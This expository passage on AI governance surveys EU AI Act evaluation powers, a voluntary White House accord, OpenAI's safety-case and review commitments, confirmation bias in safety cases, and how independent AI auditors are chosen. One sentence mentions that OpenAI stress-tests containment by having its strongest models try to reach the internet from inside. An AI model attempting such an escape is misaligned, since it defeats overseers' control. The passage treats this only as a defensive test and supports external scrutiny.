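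Under Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or if the developer's documents are insufficient. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including source code. The Act does not require regular inspections of every model. The Commission's power to enforce these rules began on 2 August 2026. In July, the EU postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, but those are a separate part of the Act.

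The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it.

On the same day, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model learns from rewards. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes the company as calling safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, and the guidelines did not cover deployment. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. OpenAI also required a safety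 review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before release. This is a firmer commitment than September's, but the Safety Advisory Group that may review these decisions and the OpenAI Foundation board committee that may oversee them are both part of OpenAI.

None of these laws or promises requires formal proof. An auditor in Illinois would have to check a proof only if the developer had promised one in its own framework. A developer might still find a proof worthwhile, because an auditor can rerun it instead of relying on the developer's word.

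### Cases written to persuade

The people who write an assurance case usually want to deploy the system, so they tend to look for evidence in its favour. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has long criticised safety cases for inviting this confirmation bias. The safety case for Britain's Nimrod patrol aircraft supports her criticism. One of the aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of 2009 found that the people involved in the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. The contractor had left more than 40% of the identified hazards open, and the independent adviser had approved the work without checking it properly.

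Bloomfield and Rushby want cases to undergo "dialectical examination", in which someone argues against the case and the people who wrote it have to answer. They think a strong case should be indefeasible, meaning that no further information would overturn its conclusion. The insurer could give one person a week and a small bonus to find a payment route that the case missed. OpenAI tests its containment in a similar way, by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet from inside.

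An auditor can also test the reviewers, for example by deleting the evidence for the route link from a copy of the case and seeing whether anyone notices, much as an engineer deliberately breaks a program to test its specification. There is little experimental evidence that any of this makes reviewers better at rejecting a bad case. A successful break-in is hard to dispute, so attacking the system itself has a better record, as the six-week attacks on the HACMS vehicles showed.

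### Auditors who want to be hired again

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, says in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* that industry can't be expected to "grade its own homework". According to Mondaq, her law bars auditors from evaluating their own earlier work or having interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the client within the previous 12 months.

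But the client still chooses and pays the auditor. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes Rif Saurous of METR, the non-profit that helped investigate OpenAI's agents, telling a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. The November report recommends that the state license verification organisations and be able to revoke the licences of those that are not independent or competent enough. It also asks the state to consider assigning auditors to companies.

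The best evidence for assigning auditors comes from pollution control. In 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published the results of a two-year experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings repeated. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

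The researchers made these changes together and later added bonuses for accuracy, so the experiment can't show what assigning auditors achieves by itself. It is also much easier to repeat a measurement of a chimney's emissions than to recheck a judgement that a developer's safety framework is adequate. A state that assigned auditors to AI companies but couldn't check their findings might therefore gain less than Gujarat did. Checking the insurer's payment limit is more like measuring the chimney, since a second auditor can rerun the solver and match the bank statements in an afternoon.
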